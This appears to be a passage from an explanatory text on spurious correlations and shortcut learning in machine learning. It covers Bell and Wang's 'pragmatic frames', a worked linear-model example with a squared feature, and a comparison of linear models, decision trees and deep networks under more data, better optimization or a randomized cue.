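Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how machine learning researchers use the word. They randomly sampled 200 of 713 papers found by keyword, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works. Very few of these 65 papers relied on a causal definition. The researchers judged correlations by their practical effects, using four standards that Bell and Wang call "pragmatic frames".

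The standards can disagree about the same cue. Here is how they might apply to the asthma term in a model for admission decisions:

| A model should use correlations that... | Does the asthma term meet the standard? |
|---|---|
| are relevant to the task | Yes, since doctors consider asthma important in pneumonia |
| generalize to new data | Yes for new patients who get the same care, but perhaps not if their care changes |
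| a person would use | No, since a doctor would expect asthma to raise the risk |
| do no social or ethical harm | No, since the model could send asthmatics home |

The causal definition doesn't answer the question either. Bell and Wang point out that the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't cause tides, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help predict tides.

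Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable is a judgement about the situation, not a fixed statistical property. If they are right, the mistake in the asthma case is using records of hospital deaths to decide who needs hospital care. An insurer could use the model's same weight on asthma without making a mistake.

Using a model can also change whether a cue is suitable. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a lender that scores borrowers by their debts and address. People could raise their score by paying off debts, which probably makes them more likely to repay a new loan, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. The address might predict repayment well until borrowers learn that it affects their score.

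This explanation doesn't predict which cue a learner will use. The source tag and the blue padding both fail at least the standards of relevance and human-likeness, yet the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the deep network on the padding. Bell and Wang allow for the learner's role, noting that infinitely many functions can fit a training set perfectly and that developers have limited control over which of them training finds. Their standards help people decide whether a model's reliance on a cue is a fault, but only after someone has discovered that reliance.

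### Which reliance would remain?

We can separate the explanations by imagining one change at a time. A developer could have unlimited data from the same source, or an optimizer that always finds the lowest training error on the existing data. The developer could instead randomize the cue, for example by pasting the source tag onto pictures chosen by coin toss.

The table shows how much a model would still rely on the cue after each change. The entries for linear models and deep networks are based on theory and experiments, while those for trees follow from how trees choose splits.

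| Change | Linear models | Decision trees | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | Cues that add information; effects of a fixed penalty or short training | Cues that add information; cues that save space in a small tree | Cues that add information; possibly easy cues if training is short |
| Perfect optimizer | Everything except the effects of short training | Everything except the effects of greedy splitting | Cues that add information; possibly others, if many rules fit perfectly |
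| Randomized cue | Only chance patterns | Only chance patterns | Only chance patterns |

With unlimited data, a model can distinguish cues that add information, as asthma probably does, from most others. This is less certain for deep networks than for linear models, because the proofs that Schölkopf and colleagues cite depend on suitable conditions, and Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on limited samples.

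For a linear model, a cue can add information simply because the model can't represent the core feature's effect. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a label equal to X², where X is equally likely to be positive or negative. Many medical measurements are roughly like this, with danger at both extremes. The best straight line through such data is flat, so X gets a weight of zero. Now add a cue:

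Y = X², where X has a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

cue = Y + noise (variance 1)

The best linear model gives X a weight of 0 and the cue a weight of 2/3, even with unlimited data. Its error is 0.67, compared with 2.0 for a model that uses neither input. If the cue keeps the same average and spread but is no longer related to the label, the linear model's error rises to 3.33. A model with a curve for X could predict the label exactly without the cue.

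Perfect optimization does not by itself prevent shortcuts. In the linear experiment by Puli and colleagues, the training loss was already close to zero, so a better optimizer could barely lower it. When many rules fit the data perfectly, the lowest training error doesn't determine which one the model learns. An exact search helps a tree when two core features matter only in combination, as with the two antibodies, but it will still choose a cue that gives a small tree the best score.

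Randomizing the cue removes systematic reliance on it in all three kinds of model. This supports the claim that shortcuts need a correlation in the training data, but it doesn't show that the correlation alone determines how much a model relies on the cue. A model could also switch to another cue that the developer did not randomize.

Giving extra weight to the training cases where the cue fails does not reliably make a model rely on the cue less. Puli and colleagues point out that when a linear model can classify every training case correctly, reweighting the cases still leads to the same max-margin classifier. Discarding some of the cases where the cue holds can lead to a different classifier that relies less on the cue, but the model then has fewer cases to learn from and may overfit.

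Randomizing a cue also doesn't show what would happen under different care. In the invented asthma example, shuffling the asthma column would have the same effect as deleting the asthma term, so the model would still underestimate the risk for asthmatics under ordinary care. To estimate that risk without assumptions about how doctors choose treatment, the hospital would have to randomize the care.

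### Would a simpler model help?

If shortcuts come from learning from correlations, replacing a deep network with a logistic regression trained on the same records doesn't address the cause. The logistic regression could rely on the shortcut even more if the core feature has a curved effect, as in the X² example. A generalized additive model would avoid that problem, but it would still learn the asthma pattern.

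If nonlinear architecture causes the extra reliance on easy cues, switching to a linear model should remove it. The switch is useful only if a weighted sum of the inputs can extract the core features. This may be realistic for a table of blood tests, but not for photographs in which a bird can appear anywhere, at any size.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the loss, and switching to logistic regression keeps that loss. A developer could instead keep the network and change the loss or the training settings. A single decision tree isn't biased toward wide margins, but it is biased toward one strong cue over several weaker core features.

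If the data don't suit the purpose, changing the model won't fix that, and the developers need different data, a different label or a different use for the predictions. A readable model may still help, because somebody can compare its rules with the decision it is supposed to support, as the pneumonia team's doctors did with asthma. A simple model with thousands of inputs may be too hard to read for this.
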